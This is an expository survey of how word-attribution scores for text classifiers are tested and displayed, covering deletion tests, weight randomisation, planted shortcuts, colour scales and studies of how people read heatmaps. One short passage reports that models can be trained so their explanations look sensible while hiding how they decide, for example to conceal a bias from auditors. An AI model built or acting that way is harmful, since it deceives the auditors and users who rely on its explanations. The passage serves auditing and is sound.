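| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with words people marked |
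|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |

Of the three real methods, attention agreed best with the people and had the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agreed least and had the highest. An analyst who chose a method by how sensible its highlights looked would have chosen attention. LIME's lead is somewhat suspect, though, because LIME computes its scores by deleting words, which gives it an advantage in a test that also deletes words.

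### Shortened texts are unlike the training data

The standard objection to these tests is that a review with its main words missing, or one reduced to two words, is unlike anything in the model's training data. The probability may then fall because the text is strange, regardless of what the missing words meant.

The comparison with random words partly addresses this, since deleting random words also produces broken text. If the strangeness of the text alone caused the drop, deleting random words should have caused a drop far larger than 0.04. But the random words are often "the" or "of", and deleting those may disrupt a sentence less than deleting its verb. A fairer comparison would use random words of the same kind as the highlighted ones.

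Another reply is to weaken words instead of deleting them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a soft version of both measures, which *Noiser* (2025) credits to Zhao and Aletras. Each token has a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the software randomly sets some of the numbers in its vector to zero:

$$x' = x \odot e, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

For sufficiency, $q = s$, so a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of the numbers in its vector. For comprehensiveness, $q = 1-s$, so the same token keeps about 20%. Unlike ordinary deletion, this method accounts for the sizes of the scores. However, it may not make the input more familiar to the model, because a vector full of random zeros doesn't correspond to a word.

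With soft masking, a comprehensiveness test erases far more of the text for a method that gives most words high scores than for one that gives most words low scores, even if both methods rank the words identically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by normalising for the information each method's scores are expected to remove.

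A more thorough solution is to change the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains the classifier on partly masked texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar input. The test then masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. Recomputing matters because words can be redundant. Once "superb" is masked, "magnificent" may become the most important word. The scores pass only if accuracy falls further than with random masking. This largely meets the objection, but only for a model trained in this way. Someone with a finished classifier would have to retrain it, and would then be testing a different model.

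*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also argues for edits that stay close to the training data. One way to get natural text is to let a language model fill each gap. *Double Trouble* (2021) tried this and found that the resulting word scores were less sensitive to scrambling the classifier's last layer than scores from plain deletion were. This is probably because the language model often puts back the same word or a synonym, which leaves little change to measure.

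Despite these problems, researchers still use the simple measures. Shilpika and colleagues reported comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2026, alongside two other deletion-based measures. It is sensible to treat a deletion result as one piece of evidence and to look for other evidence that doesn't depend on text with missing words.

### Other seeds and scrambled weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the weight-randomisation test for image classifiers. The weights hold everything a network has learned, so scrambling them should change any scores that describe the network. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. The test can scramble the whole network at once, scramble it progressively, or scramble one layer at a time.

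Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the idea to text and added a test with different seeds. They trained the same classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights of its upper layers, and compared the top quarter of tokens on texts where both copies predicted the same label. They also compared the trained classifier with a version whose upper layers were random. The measure was the number of tokens the two top quarters shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. Two random quarters would score about 14%. Averaged over four datasets and four networks, the overlaps were:

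| Method | Two trained copies | Trained copy and scrambled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP's scores differed clearly between the trained classifier and copies with scrambled classification layers. Plain gradients produced much the same highlights for both. Some overlap was expected because the scrambled copies kept their trained language encoder, the large lower part of the network.

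The 65% between two trained copies is harder to interpret. Zafar and colleagues call the copies "functionally equivalent", but they agreed on most labels, not all. Two networks can also reach the same label by relying on different words, in which case faithful scores should differ. Even so, retraining the classifier could change many of the highlighted words, so it is risky to treat them as facts about the text.

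Zafar and colleagues also found that every method beat random scores in deletion tests on the scrambled networks. They count this as a failure, which seems too harsh, because some words move even a scrambled network's output more than others, and a faithful method should find them. Still, a good deletion score is not evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible, so their advice to report the scrambled network's result as a baseline is sound.

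Scoring units larger than tokens can help. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP scores for whole sentences were more stable across seeds than token scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, and in 10 of 12 they changed more when the model's weights were scrambled. With integrated gradients, sentence scores were also more stable across seeds but did worse on the scrambling test.

A randomisation test can mislead because its outcome depends on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed, again with images. On purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, two gradient methods both passed, so the test did not favour either. An equivalent test for text would use passages with several candidate words, only some of which matter to the label.

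### Planting a shortcut

None of the checks so far can compare the scores with a known answer, because nobody knows which words the network used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created data with a known answer. They invented tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and set the label by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token meant positive and another meant negative. Under a harder rule, these tokens counted only if a third token was present, and under another, the order of two tokens determined the label. The extra examples made each dataset 20% larger.

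Before scoring anything, they checked that the model had learned the rule. Models trained with the planted examples got at least 99.7% of the planted test texts right, and models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. So nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label. A good method should then rank the planted tokens at the top. On short film-review sentences, these are the shares of planted tokens that each method ranked there:

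| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: with context | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: with context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
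| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

"Gradient length", the length of a token's gradient vector, was almost perfect for BERT. Some researchers had dismissed it because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. On the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, it typically found one of two planted tokens. The all-zero reference that Sundararajan and colleagues had used for text did badly on BERT, and increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 barely helped.

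Gradient length is also the score that barely changed when Zafar and colleagues scrambled the upper layers. The two results are compatible if gradient length mostly shows which tokens the encoder is sensitive to. Such a score would help a developer looking for shortcuts, but not a moderator who wants to know which words support a particular label.

Practitioners should run the protocol on their own architecture, with a shortcut as complicated as the ones they worry about. Real shortcuts often involve several tokens, like the "3 out of 10" that film-review classifiers have learned to rely on. An invented token that always determines the label is also easier to find than most natural shortcuts, and the published figures come from a single training run per model. Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, singles out the protocol because it provides a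 known answer about what the model relies on, which words that people mark as evidence can't provide.

The test procedure may also need testing, because a test score near zero could mean either that the attributions are wrong or that the test can't detect correct ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deals with this problem for features inside a language model, but it also applies to highlighted words. The remedy is to delete the sentiment word from sentences that contain exactly one. Deleting a positive word should lower the positive logit relative to the negative one, and a procedure that can't detect even this change isn't fit to judge any scoring method.

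### Highlights for answers taken from a passage

A language model that answers a question about a passage can use the passage or what it learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) builds cases in which the answer reveals which source the model used. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used what it learned in training. Other cases have an irrelevant passage containing a wrong answer, two passages with different false answers, or a passage like the Ankara one paired with an irrelevant one.

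The study covered four datasets and five models with up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. It compared single-token deletion, integrated gradients, attention, and a new method called MechLight, which finds the attention head (one of many attention units working in parallel) that most raises the logit of the given answer relative to that of a rival answer, then colours the text by that head's attention weights.

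Suppose an observer sees only the five highest scores in the passage and has to guess whether the model used it. With one contradicting passage, deletion scores typically removed about 20% of the observer's uncertainty, MechLight about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9%. With two contradicting passages, MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty over which one the model had used, and deletion about 18%. MechLight was the best method overall, but these figures are low for any display meant to show where an answer came from.

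Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word. With one contradicting passage, its median score was 0.310, compared with 0.345 for MechLight and 0.175 for deletion. A score of 1 means the method ranked the answer word first, and 0.5 means it ranked the word second. A method can therefore be good at finding the answer word and still be nearly useless for showing whether the model used the passage.

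All four methods got worse as passages got longer. With two long passages, deletion and integrated gradients scored the later one higher, while attention and MechLight scored the earlier one higher. Swapping the passages didn't remove the bias. Sun and colleagues can't tell how much of it comes from the models and how much from the methods, so readers have reason to be careful when the colours in a long document gather at one end.

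There are reasons not to treat the ranking as final. MechLight's inventors ran the comparison, and only their method receives the rival answer as well as the model's own. That is less of a problem for a two-class classifier, where the rival is always known. The answer word is also an imperfect standard for judging the methods, since the model may have relied just as much on the name of the club. And the paper is inconsistent about whether ordinary deletion tests would have predicted these results. One passage describes integrated gradients and attention as highly faithful, but another links the success of the other two methods to those methods' own faithfulness. Sun, whose thesis includes this work, concludes that no single measure of explanation quality is enough.

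### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show one sentiment example in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and from gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to favour certain names could find scores that support the suspicion and scores that contradict it. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had met such disagreements in their daily work.

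Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things, and someone looking for shortcuts can use whichever method found the ones planted in a test. Choosing the display that looks most reasonable is much worse, because a display can look reasonable without describing the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This may reduce confusion, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

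### What scores cannot establish

Better methods won't remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

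Imagine using such a score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the same for the second, each taken over the worst case among all the models allowed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

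which is no better than tossing a coin. The reason is that for any score one can construct models that behave in opposite ways near the input and still receive that score.

The two-word classifier shows how this can happen. Compare it with a second classifier that has no combined effect:

$$f_A = 2g - 0.5n - 3ng \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.5g - 2n$$

For "not good", $f_A$ and $f_B$ both give a total of −1.5, with Shapley values of −2.0 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", so the displays are identical. But deleting "good" raises the score of $f_A$ by 1 and lowers the score of $f_B$ by 0.5, and a reader couldn't tell from the display which will happen.

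The theorem covers features that take a range of values, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it only to discrete features with more than a few values, so it doesn't cover whether a word is present or absent. It also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on tables and images, but not on text. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than guessing on simple tables, but no method did on images.

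They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. If a moderator wants to know whether a post would keep its label without a certain word, the software can delete the word and check the label, and no theorem rules out this test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features are so strongly correlated that equally good models can rank them differently. For example, medical abstracts that contain "randomized" may usually contain "blind" too, and one network might rely more on "randomized" while a retrained copy relies more on "blind". No ranking of the two words can be both faithful to each network and stable between them, so the only way to avoid the conflict is to leave the words unranked. This is a good argument for showing ties as ties, and it suggests that some of the instability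 between seeds is unavoidable.

### Models trained to mislead, and checks people skip

All of these checks depend on nobody trying to defeat them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviews work showing that developers can build models whose explanations look pleasing but reveal nothing about how the model decides. A company could use this to hide a bias it didn't want to remove. DeYoung and colleagues cite similar work in which researchers trained models to have deceptive attention weights. An outside auditor should therefore not accept a supplier's displays, or the supplier's own tests of them, as proof that a model ignores some feature. It is safer to write pairs of ordinary texts that differ in that feature and compare the model's outputs.

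Many people who use explanations don't know how to check them, even when no one is trying to mislead them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should put foundations before new methods. They excluded nine who had used only models simple enough to read directly. Of the remaining 34, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check explanation quality.

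These percentages represent 24 and 15 people, so they are less exact than they look. Coincidentally, 70.6% of the sample worked in academia, while 17.6% worked in industry. The questions covered every kind of data. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. This probably inflates the 44.1% who said explanations had helped significantly, but its effect on the share who couldn't check the explanations is harder to guess.

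Respondents could name several ways of checking the explanations. Most commonly, they compared them with expert knowledge (44.1%), and only 35.3% had used a quantitative measure. Five people had not checked and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected.

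## Drawing the scores on the text

Scores that pass these checks can still mislead readers when displayed. Someone has to decide which tokens to merge, how large a score gets the darkest shade, and whether to show a score as small as 0.03. Many developers probably leave these decisions to a software library's defaults, which differ between libraries.

### Merging tokens into words and sentences

Most scoring methods return one number per token, but people read words. Suppose the tokenizer splits a word into three tokens that score +1.2, −0.3 and +0.1. Adding the scores gives the word +1.0, and averaging them gives +0.33. If the next word is a single token that scores +0.5, it looks half as important as the first word when scores are added, but more important when they are averaged.

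Summing a word's token scores is better for Shapley values and integrated gradients, because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. Averaging changes the total and tends to shrink the scores of rare words more, because the tokenizer usually splits them into more pieces.

Summing and averaging token scores can rank two sentences in opposite orders. A 20-token sentence with one token at +2.0 and the rest at zero has a sum of 2.0 and an average of 0.1, while a four-token sentence with every token at +0.2 has a sum of 0.8 and an average of 0.2. With sums, a slight upward error in every score could make a long paragraph the darkest on the page, because a hundred tokens at +0.03 add up to +3.0. Opposite scores also cancel, so a sentence with one word at +3 and another at −3 comes out white, like a sentence that had no effect.

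Developers have both added and averaged token scores to score longer pieces of text. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that adds up token scores for words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, as the user prefers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them to show how much each sentence influenced a later one.

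Deletion methods can avoid merging scores, because they can score a whole word or sentence directly by deleting it. The results may differ a lot from merged scores. In the two-word classifier, the leave-one-out scores for "not" and "good" add up to −4.5, but deleting the whole phrase changes the score by only 1.5. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that word scores were much more reliable when the method altered whole words than when the researchers combined scores from smaller pieces of the recording. The same is probably true of text classifiers, since a merged score includes the errors of all its pieces.

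Sometimes a developer needs to see scores for pieces of words. Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016), in *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, examined a simple statistical classifier, not a neural network, that identifies the language of a text from short runs of letters. They ran it on Twitter messages from American users whose language resembled that of largely African-American neighbourhoods. It labelled 17% of the messages as non-English, although nearly all were English. Colouring single letters showed why. "Lmao" ends in "ao", a common Portuguese ending, and the "nna" in "gonna" and "finna" made the classifier more likely to label messages as Irish Gaelic. Colouring whole words would have highlighted the same words without showing which letters caused the errors.

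### Scaling the colours

The software next has to turn each score into a shade. A common way is to divide by the largest score in the text, ignoring signs:

$$c_i = \frac{s_i}{\max_j |s_j|}$$

Suppose the three words of one document score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and those of another score 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing each score by the highest in its document turns both sets into 1, 0.5 and 0.05. A moderator would then see the same shading in both documents, even though the top word may have decided the label in the first and every word had a negligible effect in the second.

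A fixed range avoids this. DIANNA, a free explanation toolkit, colours scores on a scale from −1 to 1 unless the user changes it, and Captum, a library of scoring methods for neural networks, treats anything beyond ±1 as ±1. The second document then comes out almost white, as it should, but the first loses the difference between its two strongest words:

| Score | Colour strength, scaled to the document's maximum | Colour strength, fixed range of −1 to 1 |
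|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.1% |

For a queue of texts, using one scale for the whole collection is a sensible compromise. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, dividing every SHAP score by 0.405, the largest in their data. A single very high score can make all the others look pale, so it may be better to show the top 1% of scores in full colour and scale the rest to the value just below them. Some texts will have hardly any colour on a shared scale, but it is useful to see that their scores are low compared with the rest of the collection.

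Mapping the lowest score to one end of the color scale and the highest to the other is riskier. On a scale from blue through white to red, the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 would become red, nearly white and blue, although all three are positive. Signed scores therefore need a scale with zero fixed at the middle. Zennit, a toolkit for images, maps from minimum to maximum by default, and its *Visualizing Results* warns that the choice of scaling can greatly affect how interpretable a heatmap is.

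### Hiding small scores

Leaving words with small scores uncoloured makes a long text easier to scan, but those scores can add up. A hundred words at +0.02 together contribute as much as one word at +2.0.

Readers also tend to take a missing colour to mean that a word had no relevance. When Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate coloured words for *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, one participant gave a symbol the lowest rating because it had no colour. Another wrote that the model probably hadn't noticed a surname. Schuff and colleagues note that people seemed to treat a very light colour and no colour as different in kind, although the scores differed only slightly.

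DIANNA adds another ambiguity by giving near-zero words a white background and unscored words no background, which look the same on a white page. This matters for LIME, which often scores only a limited number of words. Grey text for unscored words would separate the two cases, and a line such as "all other words: +0.4" would show readers how much the display leaves out.

### One colour or two

Signed scores need two colours. Handler and colleagues recommend one for each direction, both fading to white at zero. If a single colour showed only the size of each score, "not" at −2.0 and "good" at +0.5 would look like a strong and a weak reason for the same label.

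Gradient length is never negative, so it needs only one colour. The tutorial for the *Learning Interpretability Tool*, from Google's PAIR research group, describes a purple scale for such scores and a separate scale for signed ones. Using separate scales is a good convention, because a reader who saw gradient lengths in red on a red-and-blue scale would conclude that every word supported the label.

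Colours mean different things in different libraries. Red marks support for a class in DIANNA, as it did in the coloured motion-sickness post, but in Captum red marks evidence against the class and green marks support. Someone who moves from one tool to the other could read every word's score with the wrong sign. Many colour-blind readers also have trouble telling red from green, a problem that Handler and colleagues mention for colour displays generally. Captum's code sets the lightness to 50% for a score of +1 (green) and 60% for −1 (red), so the two may not look equally strong.

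### Background colour, font size or bars

Handler and colleagues chose colour after informal trials. They found text of varying size hard to read and underlines visually busy, and bold and italics can show only a few levels.

*Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues, 2016) seems to contradict this. It ranked nine techniques, and larger type worked best on its own. But the task was to find words, as Johnson explains in slides about the paper. Forty-five people searched under time pressure for 20 highlighted words among 673, and every word was either highlighted or not. This is a good test of how to mark the five most important words in an abstract, but readers of graded scores must also judge which of two words has the higher score.

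Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested that judgement for type size in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*. Across 12 experiments, 301 people saw clouds of words and picked the larger of two marked ones. In an experiment with English words, at the smallest difference in size, they were right 99% of the time when the larger word was also longer, 94% when both had the same number of letters, and 87% when the larger word was shorter. Accuracy fell further in several experiments with made-up words, to around 50%, no better than guessing, when tall letters such as "b" and "p" made the smaller word look taller. Putting each word in a coloured box sized to its value improved the judgements.

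Background colour could have a similar problem, because a long word gets a larger patch. Tenney and colleagues warn that long segments will look more important than their scores imply, though this didn't seem to matter much in a few informal trials. Their tool shows running text because boxes around separate tokens make a long prompt hard to scan, but users can switch back to the boxes.

### How people rate coloured words

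To measure the effect, Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and told them that a model was judging the sentiment of short reviews. Each person saw 150 sentences with the words on red backgrounds of varying strength, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7, for a total of 7,500 ratings.

The colours were random and differed from person to person, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning. Any effect of length or meaning on the ratings therefore had to come from the readers. To find such effects, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each factor and allows for people who consistently rate high or low.

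Colour strength had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly read the display as intended. But among words of the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise probably reflects the larger patch of colour, since every letter had the same width, but the fall is harder to explain.

Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long sentence shows more shades, so people hesitate to give a top rating when they don't know how dark the colour can get. Ratings also depended on a word's rank within its sentence, and one participant described counting the levels of highlighting to work out that rank. So people were partly comparing words with each other instead of judging each colour on its own.

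Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones of the same colour. People seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no obvious reason for it to be important. This habit is worrying when people are looking for shortcuts the classifier has learned, because a full stop that affects a sentiment prediction is the kind of thing the display should reveal.

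Ratings also rose over the 150 sentences and showed no sign of levelling off. People may have given lower ratings at the start to leave room for stronger examples. A reviewer's tenth judgement of the day may therefore not be comparable with the hundredth.

The German follow-up had 25 participants, 3,750 ratings and a fact-checking task. Another follow-up replaced the random colours with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. It collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people, a third of them on the ordinary heatmap and the rest on two alternatives. Jacovi and colleagues later repeated the random-colour experiment with 64 people and sentences from Wikipedia. These are the factors that had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

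| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
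| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |

Only word length appears in every column. The sentiment result comes from one experiment, although the German participants' comments showed that they also mixed their own opinions with the model's output. A "no" in the integrated-gradients column is weak evidence because each person saw only 50 sentences with the ordinary heatmap, so a slow drift had less time to appear. In the German experiment, the drift levelled off about halfway through.

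### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. For example, if "New" is dark and "York" is pale, "York" might seem more important because it belongs to a dark phrase, or less important because it is paler than "New".

With random colours, the importance rating of a word with a medium-strength colour moved towards the strength of its left neighbour's colour when the two words formed a phrase, so a dark "New" raised the rating of "York". When the words didn't belong to the same phrase, the effect reversed, and a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. Very strong or very weak colours could suppress the effect within a phrase.

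A second experiment, with 36 people and SHAP scores from a real model, also found both effects, but this time the phrase effects came from the right neighbour. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours do not. Because the direction differed between the experiments, it is too uncertain to base a correction on. The results still support colouring "New York" as one unit, with a score for the whole phrase, when the two words work together.

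### What bars and colour correction repaired

The two alternatives in the integrated-gradients experiment were bar charts and corrected colours. The bar chart gave every word a bar in a separate area with a fixed top and bottom, so a long word took up no more of the chart than a short one. Word length no longer had an influence, and ratings were about 0.4 of a point lower overall on the seven-point scale.

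The bars didn't remove most of the other influences. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging words by their rank, but rank still affected their judgments.

Colour correction keeps the heatmap and changes the shades. From the first experiment, Schuff and colleagues had a model $u$ that predicts how important a word will seem, given its colour strength $s$ and its circumstances $x$, such as its length and the length of the sentence. The predicted bias is the difference from how important the same colour would seem in a neutral setting:

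$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

The software makes a word paler if $b$ is positive and darker if $b$ is negative. It repeats these adjustments across the sentence many times, because changing one word changes the rank of the others. For the review "Great people!", the model predicted that this removed 94.9% of the bias, but that figure doesn't show how real readers responded.

When real readers used the corrected heatmap, their ratings no longer drifted over time. But repeated exposure had no significant effect on the ordinary heatmap in that experiment either, so the correction had less drift to remove than this result suggests. Word length still influenced ratings just as strongly, though in a different way, and the correction raised ratings overall by about 0.7 of a point. It can also give two words with the same score different shades, so no legend can translate the colours back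 into scores. Bars seem a safer way to correct for word length, but nothing in these experiments corrected the other influences on ratings.

### What medical experts preferred

Bars did much worse when Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked people what they found helpful. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, five medical experts each sorted 200 biomedical articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial, with a label suggested by a transformer. They saw either plain text or text with the model's attention weights shown as background colour, text darkness, or a horizontal bar under each word. After each article, they rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability were, from 1 to 5.

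The highlighted words scored poorly, averaging around 3 at best. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, varying darkness averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. The stated probability averaged above 4 for every type of article and with every display.

The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire:

| Display | Mental demand | Frustration | Own performance, as they judged it |
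|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 46.1 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Varying text darkness | 49.1 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The experts found background colour the least demanding, but they were less frustrated and thought they did better with no highlighting. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that this is because the experts were used to the plain version of the site. With five people and widely scattered answers, chance could easily explain many of these differences. A thousand ratings from five people are also much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

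The low ratings don't necessarily count against highlighting itself, because the scores may have picked out unhelpful words. These scores were attention weights from the last layer, averaged over all heads.

These results don't contradict those of Schuff and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Carvallo and colleagues asked experts which display felt helpful, but didn't test whether they read the scores correctly. Schuff and colleagues measured whether irrelevant features of a word changed its rating. The texts also differed in length. The review sentences had at most about 11 tokens, and a row of 11 bars is easy to take in, while an abstract may need several hundred bars. A reasonable design would colour the background of the full text and put a short bar chart of the strongest words beside it, much like LIME's layout, though neither study tested that combination.

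### Numbers, confidence and the legend

The experts' ratings are a reason to print the model's probability, but people may find a number helpful without making better decisions. Their classifier also averaged 0.97 on a measure that combines missed and false labels, so they had few chances to see a high probability on a wrong answer.

A probability beside a heatmap can confuse people if the colours show contributions to a logit, because the two are on different scales. Printing a few numbers makes the connection clear. For "not good", with Shapley values and the empty text as the reference input, the display could read:

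| Part | Contribution to the lead of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.0 |
| not | −2.0 |
| good | +0.5 |
| Total | −1.5, a probability of 0.18 for "positive" |

Printing a score on every word would make a long text unreadable, so it makes sense to print scores only for the strongest words. One decimal place is enough, because retraining the classifier can change the scores a lot.

Captum's table shows the predicted label with its probability, the class that the colours explain, and the total score. It leaves out the convergence score, a field in Captum's records that can hold the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the sum should equal. A reader would need that number to notice that integrated gradients scores didn't add up to the change in output.

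Captum's legend has three coloured squares labelled "Negative", "Neutral" and "Positive", with no numbers. These labels are misleading for a sentiment classifier. If the display explains the label "negative", the word "awful" will probably be green, which is labelled "Positive" in the legend. A legend entry such as "supports the label 'negative'" avoids this confusion. DIANNA's *Source code for Text*, which runs the toolkit's dashboard, includes a short explanation of the colours and draws a separate heatmap for each class, with a colour bar that shows the range.

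A legend should also state which score gets the darkest shade and whether that shade means the same score in every text. This might discourage people from judging words only against their neighbours, but people in Schuff and colleagues' experiment still compared neighbouring words even though the bars had a fixed top and bottom.

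## Investigating a model through linked views and edited inputs

A coloured text describes one prediction, but a developer usually wants to know something broader, such as whether a sentiment classifier can handle negation. To find out, the developer picks a text that the classifier got wrong, reads the highlights, and guesses which word caused the error. They then make a counterfactual edit, changing that word to see how the prediction changes. If the result supports the guess, they look for similar texts and count how often the classifier makes the same mistake, because a single example can't support a general claim about the model.

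### Two edits to a film review

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a tool that puts all these steps on one web page. LIT shows a table of texts, an editor, and panels for predictions, word scores and accuracy. The panels are linked, so selecting texts in one updates the others.

The sentiment case study examined how well a BERT classifier handles negation in film reviews. It started from a word that might cause errors, rather than from an observed error. A search for "not" found 56 reviews, and the accuracy panel showed that the classifier had labelled all of them correctly.

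This is limited evidence that the classifier handles such reviews well. One that gets 5% of them wrong would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on 56. The classifier could also be right for a bad reason, such as treating "not" as a negative word wherever it appears.

Tenney and colleagues then opened one negative review, for which the word scores marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. They edited the sentence twice to check this:

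| Sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Negative |
| It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie. | Strongly positive |
| It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie. | Mildly positive |

Deleting "not" reversed the label, so the word mattered in this sentence, but a classifier that subtracts a fixed amount for every "not" would have done the same. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" is a better test, because a classifier that only added up good and bad words would have counted two bad ones and given a more negative prediction. This classifier's prediction became mildly positive, so it had probably learned that "not" changes the meaning of the words after it.

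The case study ends after two edits to one sentence. To support a claim about negation in general, an analyst could delete "not" from all 56 reviews and count how many labels change. Someone would have to read the edited reviews to decide the right labels, because deleting "not" from "not only funny but moving" doesn't make it negative.

LIT can produce many of the edits automatically by substituting words, translating a sentence into another language and back, or searching for small changes that flip the label. It also records which original each new text came from.

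Another case study in the same paper does include the counting. It examines a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences that mention one person by occupation ("the technician") and another person ("the customer"). Tenney and colleagues selected the occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. They measured this difference in the model's accuracy without using word scores.

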